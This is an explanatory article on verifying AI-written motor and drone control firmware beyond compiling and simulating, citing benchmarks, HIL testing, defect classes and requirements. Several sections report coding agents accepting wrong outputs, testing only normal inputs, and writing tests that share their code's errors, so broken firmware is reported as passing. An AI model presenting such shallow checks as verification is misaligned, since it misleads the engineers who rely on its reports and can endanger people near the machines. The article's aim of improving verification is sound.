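# Verifying AI-written real-time control code beyond compilation and simulation

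## What real-time control code does, and what compiling and simulating it can show

Real-time control code is software that reads sensors, computes a command and drives a physical device, repeating this cycle at a fixed rate. Each result must be both correct and on time. Drones, motor drives, pumps and car brakes all depend on such code. It is usually firmware, which is software stored on a device that operates the device's hardware directly, and it usually runs on a microcontroller, a small chip that combines a processor, memory and input/output circuits. Engineers call the thing being controlled, such as a motor, a water tank or an airframe, the plant.

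Coding agents, which are AI models that write code, run tools on it and revise it over many steps, now produce this kind of firmware. An agent at a text terminal can see that its code compiles and passes a simulation, but neither result establishes how the device will behave. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about a fifth of the programs that agents got to compile failed at runtime.

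### One cycle of the control loop

The control loop is the repeated cycle of reading, computing and driving. *Field-Oriented Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Machine*, a worked example from MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink, gives numbers for a type of motor common in hybrid cars and factory machines. A drone's motor controller can follow the same steps.

Each cycle starts with a measurement. A current sensor puts out a voltage, and a converter on the chip turns it into a whole number. The converter is one of the chip's peripherals, which are circuits beside the processor that each do one job, such as measuring a voltage, keeping time or generating pulses. Firmware operates a peripheral through registers, which the program reads and writes like memory locations but which connect to the peripheral's circuit. Reading one register fetches the latest measurement,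 and setting a single bit in another may switch on a motor output.

The firmware must convert the raw number to amperes. In the MathWorks example, zero current corresponds to a reading of about 2,252 and each count above that adds 0.0049 A, so a reading of 2,456 means about 1 A. If the programmer forgets to subtract this offset, the code still compiles, but a motor at rest appears to carry 11 A and the controller will try to correct a current that does not exist.

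Next comes the control law, the formula that turns the gap between the wanted value and the measured one into a command. Most control laws belong to the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) family. A textbook chapter, *PID Control* (2020), cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used one. Many motor loops leave out the derivative term, which gives proportional-integral control:

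$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here *e* is the error (wanted value minus measured value), *u* is the command, and the two gains *K* are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the error of the moment. The second keeps growing for as long as an error persists, and so removes the small steady gap that the first would leave. A microcontroller cannot integrate continuously, so it adds up the errors once per cycle, with *T* as the length of a cycle:

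$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\,T \sum_{j=0}^{k} e_j$$

This formula depends on the cycle time. With the gains from the MathWorks example (10 and 10,000) and a cycle of 40 microseconds, a constant error of 1 A contributes 10 through the first term at once and 0.4 more per cycle through the second. The two terms are equal after 25 cycles, or one millisecond. If the loop runs at half the intended rate while the code still assumes 40 microseconds, the sum grows at half the intended speed, even though every line of the program still matches the formula.

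The sum also needs a limit. Without one, it keeps growing while the motor is at full output, and the command then stays too high long after the error has gone. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the widely used open-source drone autopilot PX4, shows such a limit in the loop that controls rotation, along with limits on the outputs, usually at −1 and 1.

A motor's current loop controls torque by comparing the current in the windings with the requested current and adjusting the voltage to reduce the difference. A drone's attitude loop compares the craft's tilt with the requested tilt and commands a rate of rotation, which a faster inner loop achieves by changing the motors' thrust. Santoro explains in *Control Systems for Multi-rotors* that a drone has both loops because, if a glitch tips the craft to 10 degrees and leaves it there, the craft is not rotating, so the inner loop alone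 has no error to correct.

At the end of the cycle, the firmware converts the command into a driver signal, normally by pulse-width modulation (PWM). The power circuit switches the supply to the motor on and off thousands of times a second, and the fraction of time the supply is on sets the average voltage.

The loop then waits for its next cycle. A timer peripheral starts that cycle by raising an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its task, run a short routine and then resume the task. A gyroscope can instead trigger the cycle each time it has a new sample. Santoro gives 200 to 500 cycles per second as the usual rate for a drone's inner loop. Motor current changes much faster, and MathWorks runs its motor-current loop at 25,000 cycles per second. That loop sits inside a speed loop that runs every 5 milliseconds, or once every 125 cycles of the current loop.

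### Why a late answer is a wrong one

At 25,000 cycles per second, the firmware has 40 microseconds before the next cycle begins. This is its deadline, the time by which a computation must finish for its result to be usable. On the 150 MHz processor in the MathWorks example, 40 microseconds is 6,000 clock ticks. The control loop cannot use all of them because radio messages, logging and other interrupts run on the same processor.

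If the result misses the deadline by a full cycle, the old voltages stay on the windings while the rotor keeps turning. The motor in the example has four pole pairs, so its magnetic pattern goes round four times for each turn of the shaft. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, the pattern moves almost 6 degrees in 40 microseconds, so the voltages suit a position the rotor has already passed. One miss hardly matters, but after sixteen in a row the voltages are a quarter turn of the magnetic pattern behind the rotor, even if the code computed each of them correctly.

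The slowest cycle therefore determines whether the code meets its deadlines, and an average execution time can hide it. In the MathWorks example, execution time spikes at regular intervals because every 125th cycle runs the speed loop as well as the current loop.

### The ladder of checks

Engineers move from the text of a program to the working machine in stages, and most stages add a real part or replace a model with one. The binary in the table is the file of machine instructions that the compiler produces. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing runs the real controller board against a real-time simulation of the plant.

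| Check | What is real | What is modelled or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The source code and the compiler | Everything else; no code runs |
| Tests on a desktop computer | The source code, on a different processor | The chip and its peripherals are missing; a test script supplies the inputs |
| Simulation of the plant | The control code, usually still on a desktop computer | Motor or airframe, sensors, and the passage of time |
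| Emulation of the chip | The binary that would go onto the device | Processor, peripherals, attached parts, plant |
| HIL testing | The board, the binary, the clock and, in a full set-up, the electrical signals | Motor or airframe, power electronics, sensors |
| The real machine | Everything | Nothing, but the test covers only the conditions of the day |

A successful compile shows that the source follows the grammar and type rules of its language, that every function and variable it names exists somewhere, and that the tools could build a binary that fits the chip's memory. Compiling does not check what the numbers in the code mean, so code with a wrong register address can still compile. Zhao and colleagues list wrong register bits, inverted pin polarity, wrong sensor scaling and protocol timing violations among the faults that compilation misses.

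Tests on a desktop computer run the same source with chosen inputs. They reveal the missing offset, provided that the test's expected value came from the sensor's data sheet and not from the code. Other faults depend on how the target processor differs from the desktop. MathWorks' *How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?* lists word length, floating-point support, memory layout and interrupt behaviour among the differences. On many small microcontrollers an ordinary integer can't exceed 32,767, so multiplying 300 by 200 typically gives −5,536 on the chip and 60,000 on the desktop.

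To catch that, an engineer can run the control code on the real chip while a desktop computer still supplies the inputs, a check known as processor-in-the-loop. The MathWorks motor example does this and reports zero difference between the chip's output and the simulation's. However, the command printed for the comparison subtracts the chip's output from itself, so it would return zero for any code. The plotted curves do look the same, and this is probably a documentation error, but a passing result alone doesn't show that the check could have failed.

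### What a passed simulation rests on

In a plant simulation, equations for the motor or airframe compute how the machine would respond to the controller's output and return new sensor values. PX4's *Simulation* describes how a drone simulator and the flight code run in lockstep. The simulator sends a timestamped sensor message, and the flight code runs one iteration and returns its motor commands. The simulator waits for those commands before it advances the physics and computes the next message. Lockstep lets a powerful desktop machine run a flight at six to ten times real speed, or pause it halfway. It also makes a late output impossible because simulated time stops until the output arrives, so flight code that needed 40 milliseconds per cycle instead of 40 microseconds would fly the same simulated path.

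Passing a simulation test shows only that the control code kept the modelled machine within the limits the test checked, in the scenarios tried and with the equations and parameter values supplied. Simulation is still useful because a controller that oscillates in simulation will very likely oscillate on the motor, and because an engineer can see, without damaging equipment, what happens when a sensor drops out.

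The simulation makes assumptions about everything around the code. Simulated sensors return the true value, or the true value plus whatever noise someone modeled. They do not drift as they warm up or pick up interference from the motor's switching. Outputs take effect instantly, and no other task competes for the processor. MathWorks describes the exchange between controller and plant at every stage before HIL as "instantaneous, perfectly ordered". Its motor example adds the peripheral and interrupt code only in the final implementation, after the tests, so the timing result covers only the controller.

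Emulation, which runs the device's own binary instruction by instruction on another computer, removes some of these assumptions. Zhao and colleagues built an environment that connects emulated chips to a circuit simulator and to models of 41 sensors, displays and other parts, so a wrong register bit or an inverted pin has visible effects. To check the emulation, they ran 60 programs on real boards, and the behaviour matched in 59 cases. In the remaining case, the firmware never read one of a compass chip's three axes. The model followed the data sheet and stopped updating the reading, but the chip on the board was a clone that did not behave this way, so the faulty program appeared to work there.

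That is good agreement, but for devices such as keypad locks and water-level displays, where a few microseconds either way do not matter. In a current loop, they can. QEMU, the open-source emulator that Zhao and colleagues used for one of their chips, does not model how long an instruction takes on real hardware, according to QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*. Intel's *Understanding Simics Timing* describes a similar default in another simulator, Simics, which normally executes one instruction per clock cycle, whereas the time on a real chip depends on memory delays and contention inside the processor. An emulator can therefore show that firmware takes a sample every half second as intended, but not that the control loop finishes in 40 microseconds.

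Emulated tests also vary in how much of the firmware they exercise. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) ran agents' firmware in QEMU against simulated tanks and heaters, and replaced the sensor and actuator circuits with lines of text over a serial link. The firmware receives a line giving the water level and answers with a line that turns the pump on. This tests control logic and timeouts well, but it does not test converters, scaling or PWM output. García-Carrasco and colleagues write that simulation does not replace validation on a real device.

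Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing runs the control code in real time. In MathWorks' *Field-Oriented Control (FOC) of PMSM Using Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Simulation*, the controller board sends out actual PWM signals, and a reconfigurable chip computes the motor's response fast enough to return current and position signals in real time. The drone version tests less of the hardware. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes normal firmware running on a real flight controller, which starts none of its real sensors and receives simulated readings over a cable. PX4's documentation is inconsistent about how much of the standard code this exercises. According to that page, desktop simulation executes more of it, but according to PX4's *Hardware Simulation*, simulation on the flight controller does. A report that a drone controller "passed HIL" is therefore hard to interpret without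 knowing which drivers the test bypassed.

How many test stages a project needs depends on the speed of the plant. MathWorks suggests that for a slow system such as battery cooling, a research prototype may need only a test that runs the code on the real processor with a simulated plant that waits for the processor. A motor drive needs more, because a desktop computer cannot simulate the motor quickly enough to close the loop.

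Four methods provide assurance beyond a clean compile and a passed simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing runs the code on the real board with real timing, but only in the scenarios someone scripts. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, checked by a tool, that can cover every input, but only for the property someone wrote down and under the proof's assumptions about the hardware. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism for handling the errors that remain. It checks the machine during operation and acts when the machine nears a stated limit, for instance by stopping the motor or switching to a simpler backup controller. Human sign-off is a named person's decision to release the code based on stated evidence, and it is only as reliable as that evidence and the person's ability to judge it.

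## How AI-written firmware fails after it compiles

An engineer choosing among these methods needs to know which faults AI-written firmware tends to contain. Zhao and colleagues counted them in November 2026 with EmbedGym, their emulated test environment. They gave eight models 598 tasks, each requiring a program that works with parts such as sensors, buttons, displays, motors or radio links.

The tasks come from 117 specifications, and the researchers repeated most of them on six combinations of chip and software framework. The agent receives a description of the desired behaviour and a wiring table, but never sees the test. A typical test script sets a temperature sensor to 31 °C, presses a button after one second, and checks at 2 and 2.5 seconds that the display shows 31 and the alarm light is on. A program passes only if it compiles, starts and meets every check.

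### What agents miss when they cannot change the inputs

Each model attempted every task with three levels of feedback. At the first level, it received only compiler messages. At the second, it also received the text that the running program sent over a serial link. At the third, full interaction, it could also change sensor values, press buttons, and inspect pins and displays.

Given only compiler messages, agents produced a program that compiled in 99.7% of attempts, but 19.9% of those programs failed when run. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% across models and also depended on the framework. Pass rates averaged 9 percentage points lower on ESP-IDF and 12 points lower on Zephyr than on Arduino, which hides most of a chip's registers behind simple functions. On ESP-IDF and Zephyr, the programmer configures more of the hardware directly. Motor controllers usually need such direct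 configuration because the timer that generates the PWM signal must also trigger the current measurement at the right moment.

Serial text raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 points. Agents failed 7.1% of tasks with the compiler alone but passed them with serial text, and the reverse happened on 6.1%. Each attempt started afresh, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. One case, in which the agent had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient mode every second, shows why the text helped so little. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode, and the program printed an ultraviolet reading of 0. A working sensor would also read 0 indoors, and the agent accepted the result. With full interaction, the agent set the ultraviolet level to 1,500, saw that the program still printed 0, and found the wrong bit.

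Full interaction raised the pass rate to 89.1%. Zhao and colleagues examined 309 tasks that agents failed with only the compiler but solved with full interaction. In 33.0% of these tasks, changing an input exposed a reversed threshold or pin polarity. In another 27.2%, it exposed a wrong register address, bit pattern or scaling formula. Agents solved 25.6% by working through runtime errors over several rounds, and the remaining 14.2% by looking at a display, light or PWM output instead of the serial text.

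The researchers also traced 501 failures that remained despite full interaction, leaving out those caused by the test set-up. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its simulator output. In 34.9%, the agent had tried only normal inputs and never the edge case that failed. In another 18.8%, the agent reached its limit of 100 steps or one dollar per task. In only about 3%, the agent had never run the simulator with changed inputs. A person reviewing agent-written firmware should therefore read the agent's test logs, not just its report that the tests passed.

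### How broken programs pass their tests

Zhao and colleagues also measured what share of the programs accepted by two rules from earlier studies would fail the hidden checks. When the rule was successful compilation, the share was 29.0% to 38.7%, depending on the chip. When the rule was a check of the text that the program printed about itself, it was 24.9% to 37.6%. One sentence in the paper wrongly describes these figures as the share of broken programs that the rules accept. For compilation, that share must be much higher, since the rule accepts every broken program that compiles.

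The rule based on printed text comes from *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The system writes a program, adds lines that print what the program is doing, loads it onto a real board, and asks a language model whether the printout looks right. It completed 86.5% of 355 tasks. Its reported "coding accuracy" of 95.7% on those tasks is only the share of library calls that match a reference.

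Their worked example shows how such a check can go wrong. A light should turn on above 30 °C, but the faulty code sets the pin low, which turns the light off, and then prints that the light is on. In the example, the log at 32 °C shows "off", and the language model detects the error. But the code as published would have logged "on", and the check would have passed. The system also deletes the added print lines after the test and loads the shortened program, so the program put into service differs slightly from the one that passed. Removing those lines changes the timing, which hardly matters in a temperature display but does matter in a fast control loop.

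Agents that write their own tests face a similar problem. In a benchmark that appeared in October 2026, García-Carrasco and colleagues tested seven models on five control tasks under four kinds of feedback, repeating each combination three times, for 420 runs. In the main condition, the agent wrote its own tests, ran the firmware against the simulated plant and submitted once to a hidden test. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 such runs. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 8, compared with 10 when it had to submit without the tools for checking its work. That gap could easily be chance, since the researchers calculate that with 15 runs per model in each condition, only differences of roughly 45 percentage points or more would show up reliably.

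The hardest task controls a tank that filters, settles and drains a liquid. The firmware must count three valid clear readings in a row, wait at least 400 milliseconds, and only then open the drain. If the liquid turns cloudy while it is settling or draining, the firmware must go back to filtering and reset its count. A single threshold rule cannot do this, because the right output depends on what has already happened and when. GPT-5.4 passed two of its three runs in the main condition, and no other model passed any.

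The researchers illustrate a false pass with their easiest task, a pump that must start when the water level falls below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. An agent may submit its firmware after seeing the pump respond correctly at both thresholds. The brief also requires the pump to keep its previous state between 30 and 80, and to stop if no valid reading arrives for one second. Firmware that ignores both requirements would still pass the agent's test. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the example matches the edge cases that agents left untested in EmbedGym.

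### What the benchmarks leave out

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested two GPT-5.4 models and five versions of Qwen 3.5. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, passing 98.2% of tasks with full interaction. The two studies used different tasks, so this score does not show how well GPT-6.1 Sol would handle the filter tank.

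Both benchmarks rely mainly on emulators. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran every program on a real board. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code for 42 tasks on each of three boards, with no chance to revise it. Of the 126 programs, 115 compiled, but 28 of those (24%) misbehaved on the board. For the most complex tasks, which combined several devices or used interrupts, 17 of the 37 programs that compiled misbehaved.

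When the model had short notes by human experts on each part and framework, 120 of its 126 programs worked at the first attempt, compared with 87 when it had no notes. The experts had seen the model's faulty code for the same tasks before they wrote the notes, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. Notes that another model wrote from memory did not help, and only 84 programs worked with them.

Few tasks in any of these studies resemble a motor or flight control loop. Of the 117 EmbedGym specifications, 15 concern motion and 10 concern actuators, and one has a two-motor robot follow a line. García-Carrasco and colleagues left out firmware that relies heavily on interrupts. Yang and colleagues write that their system may not handle concurrent or real-time tasks.

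An earlier benchmark, *EMBEDAGENT* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), is even further from fast control. It tested ten models, and the best solved 55.6% of 126 simple tasks when it had the circuit diagram. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the score is now mainly of historical interest. The tests ran in a browser-based simulator, and every state had to last at least two seconds to allow for network delays. A motor-current loop at 25,000 cycles per second completes 50,000 cycles in that time. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can write a current loop with a 40-microsecond deadline.

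### AI-written code for motors and drones

*LITHE* (2026) comes closer to fast motor control. It describes a system that replaces a robot's control code while the robot is running. A language model read measurements from a one-joint robot arm and wrote new control code in C++, which the system loaded into a loop running 1,000 times per second. The model first wrote two controllers that held a constant torque, to measure where the arm settled. It then added a feed-forward term, which computes part of the command in advance instead of waiting for an error to appear. No cycle missed its deadline, in large part because the system around the model keeps the slow work of loading new code away from the control loop. The trial used one arm, and its loop ran 25 times slower than the motor-current loop described earlier.

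The firmware in *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework* (2025) has a simpler job. It receives commands such as "forward" or "left" and sets the PWM signals for two motors. A logic analyser, which records digital signals, measured on-times of 39.2% for forward and 58.8% for left. These match settings of 100 and 150 on the 0-to-255 scale that many boards use. The measurement confirms that the signals reached the motor driver, but it does not show how the motors moved.

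Other projects stop at an earlier stage of testing or don't test AI-written firmware. *GenControl* (2025) uses AI to design control algorithms and leaves HIL and real-world tests to future work. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) runs model-written firmware in a virtual real-time system, injects faults and returns the problems it finds to the model for repair. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), language models fly missions by sending commands to the existing autopilots ArduPilot and PX4. Its 863 scored trials test the models' piloting, not their ability to write flight firmware.

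The same distinction applies to an older case. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had AI models write all of the roughly 10,000 lines of a drone's command station in about 100 working hours. The program ran on a small Linux computer aboard the drone and served a web page with a map and buttons for take-off, landing and return. ArduPilot, on a separate flight controller, still kept the drone level and drove its motors. In test flights, the drone once ignored a take-off command and once failed to update its position on the map. Burke flew over an empty field, with a manual remote control ready and a software boundary on where the drone could go.

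Burke judged that AI in the summer of 2025 could not write flight-control firmware such as the million-line ArduPilot. That judgement was based on models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is no guide to current ones. Still, anyone who reads that AI wrote a drone's software needs to know which computer the code ran on, because a fault in a command station can send a drone to the wrong place, while a fault in the motor controller can make it fall.

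### Ten classes of defect

The ten classes below cover the faults that a check of motor-control firmware should look for. Each example is two lines of C that would compile and could appear in a drone's motor controller. If a defect fits more than one class, the best label is the one that names what an engineer would have to change.

The evidence that AI-written code contains these defects is uneven. Reversed logic and errors in registers or scaling account for 60% of the 309 repaired EmbedGym tasks. Data races and slow-onset faults are well known in human-written firmware, but short tests with few interrupts would rarely reveal them, so their absence from the benchmark results is little evidence that AI-written code lacks them.

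1. Wrong register or address

   ```c
   #define DUTY_A (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x40012C38) // data sheet: 0x40012C34
   DUTY_A = duty_a;
   ```

The address belongs to the neighbouring register, which controls winding B, so the value meant for winding A goes there and winding A keeps its old setting. The wrong control bit in the ultraviolet sensor task is the same kind of defect.

2. Reversed sign or polarity

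   ```c
   float error = measured_current - wanted_current; // should be wanted - measured
   voltage = Kp * error + integral;
   ```

Control code with a reversed sign raises the voltage when the current is too high, which pushes the current higher still. The motor goes to one of its limits within a few cycles. A reversed sign in a less active part of the code, such as the braking logic, can stay hidden until someone brakes.

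3. Wrong units or scaling

   ```c
   float angle = encoder_count * 360.0f / 4096; // degrees
   float s = sinf(angle);                       // sinf expects radians
   ```

The result is correct at an angle of zero, so a test with the rotor parked at zero passes. At 180 degrees the sine should be 0, but this code gives about −0.8.

4. Overflow or integrator wind-up

   ```c
   integral += Ki * T * error;                      // the sum has no limit
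   voltage = clamp(Kp * error + integral, -24, 24);
   ```

In both faults, a stored number leaves the range that the rest of the code assumes. If something blocks the propeller and the error stays at 1 A, the sum reaches 24 after 60 cycles and 10,000 after one second with the gains used earlier. When the propeller comes free, an opposite error of 1 A would need almost another second to bring the command down from its limit. The earlier negative product of 300 and 200 is an integer overflow.

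5. Stale sensor data accepted

   ```c
   if (gyro_ready()) rate = gyro_read();
   command = rate_controller(wanted_rate, rate); // also runs on an old rate
   ```

If the gyroscope stops responding, the controller keeps correcting for the last rotation it measured, whatever the drone is now doing. The code needs to record when each reading arrived and reject readings that are too old. The pump task applies the same rule with a longer time limit of one second.

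6. Missed deadline or added delay

   ```c
   run_current_loop();        // a new cycle starts every 40 microseconds
   printf("%f\n", current);   // waits for the serial port
   ```

At 115,200 bits per second, a common serial speed, sending a single character takes about 87 microseconds. If a print call has to wait for the port, one character is enough to miss two deadlines. An agent can cause this fault by adding print statements while debugging.

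7. Data race

   ```c
   target.angle = a; target.torque = t;   // main program
   apply(target.angle, target.torque);    // interrupt routine
   ```

In a data race, two parts of a program use the same data without coordination, and at least one of them changes it. Here the interrupt may run between the two assignments and use the new angle with the old torque. If the gap between them lasts 2 of the 6,000 clock ticks in a cycle, and the main program updates the target 200 times a second at random moments, the fault occurs about once every 15 seconds. It may not recur when an engineer repeats the test.

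8. Wrong fault response

   ```c
   if (motor_temp > 100.0f)
       disable_all_motors();   // safe on a bench, a crash in the air
   ```

AI-written firmware can correctly detect a fault, such as a high temperature, and then respond to it wrongly. The safe state, which is the condition a device must enter on a fault, depends on the device. It is off for a motor on a bench, but usually a controlled descent at reduced power for a drone in flight. A test that checks only whether the code detected the high temperature would pass even if the code then entered the wrong state.

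9. Missing or wrong requirement

   ```c
   if (throttle == 0)
       stop_motor();   // exactly as specified
   ```

This rule makes sense on the ground. But the pilot may also close the throttle in a fast descent, when the drone needs its motors to stay level. The code matches its specification, so it passes every test based on that specification. Li and colleagues met a milder case with a rotary knob that reports which way it turns. Manufacturers disagree on which signal means clockwise, so if the task doesn't specify the model, no program can be right for every knob.

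10. Slow-onset fault

    ```c
    uint32_t deadline = last_gyro_time + 100000; // microseconds
    if (now_us() > deadline) gyro_failed();
    ```

A 32-bit counter of microseconds returns to zero after about 71.6 minutes. In the last tenth of a second before that, the sum in the first line overflows to a small number while the clock is still near its maximum, so the code reports that a working gyroscope has failed. A 20-minute test flight from power-on would never reach this point, but a drone that waits on the ground for an hour before take-off would reach it in the air.

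## Writing the requirements and keeping the tests independent

Code can pass every test and still crash a drone if it correctly implements a wrong requirement, such as stopping the motors whenever the throttle closes. Verification therefore starts with the requirements, which are based on the hazards, the ways the machine can hurt someone or destroy itself.

### From hazards to limits

One motor controller on a four-propeller drone serves as an example. Its microcontroller runs at 170 MHz. The supply is 24 V, the motor has an inductance of 100 µH, and a current above 30 A can destroy the transistors that switch it. The current loop runs every 50 µs, which leaves 8,500 clock cycles for each pass. A speed loop runs every 1 ms and sets the current that the current loop must deliver. A telemetry task runs every 10 ms and reports to the flight controller, a separate board that sets each motor's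 target speed.

An engineer begins by listing what can go wrong physically. A propeller can start while someone's hand is next to it, a motor can stop in the air, and too much current can burn the windings or the transistors. Switching the motor off protects hands and transistors but can make the drone fall, so off is the safe state only on the ground. In the air, the motor should keep following the flight controller's commands, at reduced power if necessary, because a motor controller has no data on the drone's tilt and cannot land it alone.

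Each limit then needs a number, a unit and a definition of the quantity. "30 A" could mean the highest instantaneous current or the root-mean-square (RMS) value, a kind of average that reflects heating. A sine-wave current of 30 A RMS peaks at about 42 A, which would destroy these transistors.

Time limits come from the physics of the plant. The current in a winding rises at a rate equal to the voltage divided by the inductance:

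$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{V}{L} = \frac{24\ \text{V}}{100\ \mu\text{H}} = 0.24\ \text{A per µs}$$

This ignores the winding's resistance and the voltage the turning motor generates. At that rate, the current can rise 12 A in one pass of the loop. Software that reads the current once per pass could read 29 A on one pass and 41 A on the next, so code alone cannot guarantee the 30 A limit. The controller also needs a comparator, a circuit that continuously monitors the current and switches the outputs off without waiting for the processor. If the comparator trips at 28 A and acts within 5 µs, the current rises another 1.2 A and stays below 30 A.

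That result depends on the assumed inductance, which belongs in the requirements too. A motor's iron core can saturate at high current, which lowers the inductance. At 50 µH, the current would rise 2.4 A in those 5 µs and exceed the limit.

For every input, the engineer also decides how old a reading may be, what the controller does when a reading is too old, and what the outputs do before the first valid reading arrives. The last point is easy to forget. In one task set by García-Carrasco and colleagues, a pressure vessel must keep its vent open until both the pressure sensor and the door sensor have sent a valid reading, and each sensor has its own time limit. Some limits must also apply to the plant and not just to the commands. In another of their tasks, the firmware must switch a heater off above 52 °C, and the chamber must never exceed 56 °C. Because the chamber keeps warming after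 the heater goes off, firmware can obey the first rule and still break the second.

Eight requirements for the motor controller follow. The limits are illustrative, and a real project would take them from data sheets and measurements.

| No. | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The instantaneous current in every winding shall stay between −30 A and 30 A. | Burnt windings or transistors |
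| R2 | When the requested current changes by up to 10 A, the measured current shall be within 1 A of the new request from 0.5 ms after the change until the next change. | Wrong thrust |
| R3 | Each pass of the current loop shall write its new PWM values within 50 µs of its start. | Voltages that suit an old rotor position |
| R4 | If a pass starts without a new current reading, the controller shall switch the outputs off for that pass. After 20 such passes in a row (1 ms), it shall keep them off and report a sensor fault. | Uncontrolled current |
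| R5 | If valid speed commands stop arriving in flight, the controller shall hold the last commanded speed for 250 ms and then stop the motor. | A fall after a brief glitch, or a runaway propeller |
| R6 | If the motor is hotter than 100 °C in flight, the controller shall lower its current limit to 15 A within 100 ms and keep the motor running. | Overheating, or a fall |
| R7 | Until the pilot arms the drone, the outputs shall stay off, whatever speed command arrives. | Injury on the ground |
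| R8 | The controller shall send a telemetry message every 10 ms, give or take 1 ms, without breaking R3. | Faults that the flight controller cannot see |

R4 and R5 can each result in a motor stopping in the air. This involves a trade-off between two hazards, which a person should decide, not the coding agent.

### From a vague requirement to a formula

Real requirements often start out much looser. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes an aircraft engine controller that had to meet its control objectives under sensor faults, with settling time and overshoot "within predefined, acceptable limits". Nobody can test that without knowing the limits. R2 is a similar requirement for the motor, but it specifies a settling time of 0.5 ms and an error of 1 A, so a test can show whether the controller meets it.

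Translating a requirement into formal notation doesn't supply missing numbers. The engine project used FRET, a NASA tool that builds each requirement from fixed slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), the first translation of such a requirement just put "controlObjectives" in the response slot. The result was still untestable, but the exercise helped the researchers find the ambiguous parts. By the end, 14 requirements in ordinary language had become 42 formal ones, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025).

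For machines whose values change continuously, engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL), which combines limits on measured signals with limits on time. A first attempt at R6 looks like this:

$$G_{[0,1200]}\big(\theta > 100 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,0.1]}\,(I_{\text{lim}} \le 15)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the motor temperature in °C and *I*<sub>lim</sub> is the controller's current limit in amperes. *G* stands for "globally", so the condition in the large brackets must hold at every moment from 0 to 1,200 seconds, the length of a 20-minute flight. The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. *F* stands for "eventually", which here means at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds. STL also has *U*, "until", for a condition that must hold until another becomes true, such as outputs staying off until the pilot arms the drone.

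Writing R6 this way shows that the English sentence doesn't specify how long the reduction should last, so the code and the test could have used different durations. *F* requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so the formula is true even if the limit drops to 15 A for an instant and then goes back up. Putting *G*<sub>[0,1]</sub> in front of the last condition would require the limit to stay down for at least a second.

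STL also gives a margin, called robustness. For R1, it is 30 A minus the largest absolute current in the recording. A peak of 27 A gives a margin of 3 A, and a peak of 31.5 A gives −1.5 A, a violation. Search tools look for failures by changing the simulated inputs until the margin falls below zero. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to choose the inputs, and on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements this took fewer simulations on average than existing tools. A recording with one sample per 50 µs pass can miss a peak between samples, which would make the calculated margin too high.

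Language models can also help with the translation. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn 58 aerospace requirements into checks in C, and 46 of them (79%) were logically equivalent to checks written by hand. In one mismatch, the human team had assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which the document did not state. In another, the model followed the document's incorrect description of a voting system. The comparison also uncovered a human error that would have hidden any input above 50. A current model would probably do better than one from 2024, but it still cannot recover a number missing from the requirements.

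### One misreading in both code and tests

Suppose R1 required only that "the current shall not exceed 30 A", and a coding agent took this to mean RMS current. The agent would write code that allows peaks of 42 A, then a test that checks the RMS value of the simulated current against 30 A. The test would pass, and so would further tests from the same agent, because they would use the same interpretation.

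Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect using faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

Asking models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not help as long as they could see the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it had to check them, but still caught fewer faults than when it worked from the description alone. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was above 94% either way, so it did not reveal the difference. Stronger models may well catch more faults, since most of those tested were small and the researchers kept only faults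 that were hard to find, but the gap appeared in all five models.

Other studies support this. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models generated from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in most of the agent's failed cases, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden tests.

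Agents usually write the code before the tests, which is the riskier order. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 code changes that included tests. The agent wrote all its tests after the last necessary change to the code in 52% of them, and wrote any tests beforehand in only 17%.

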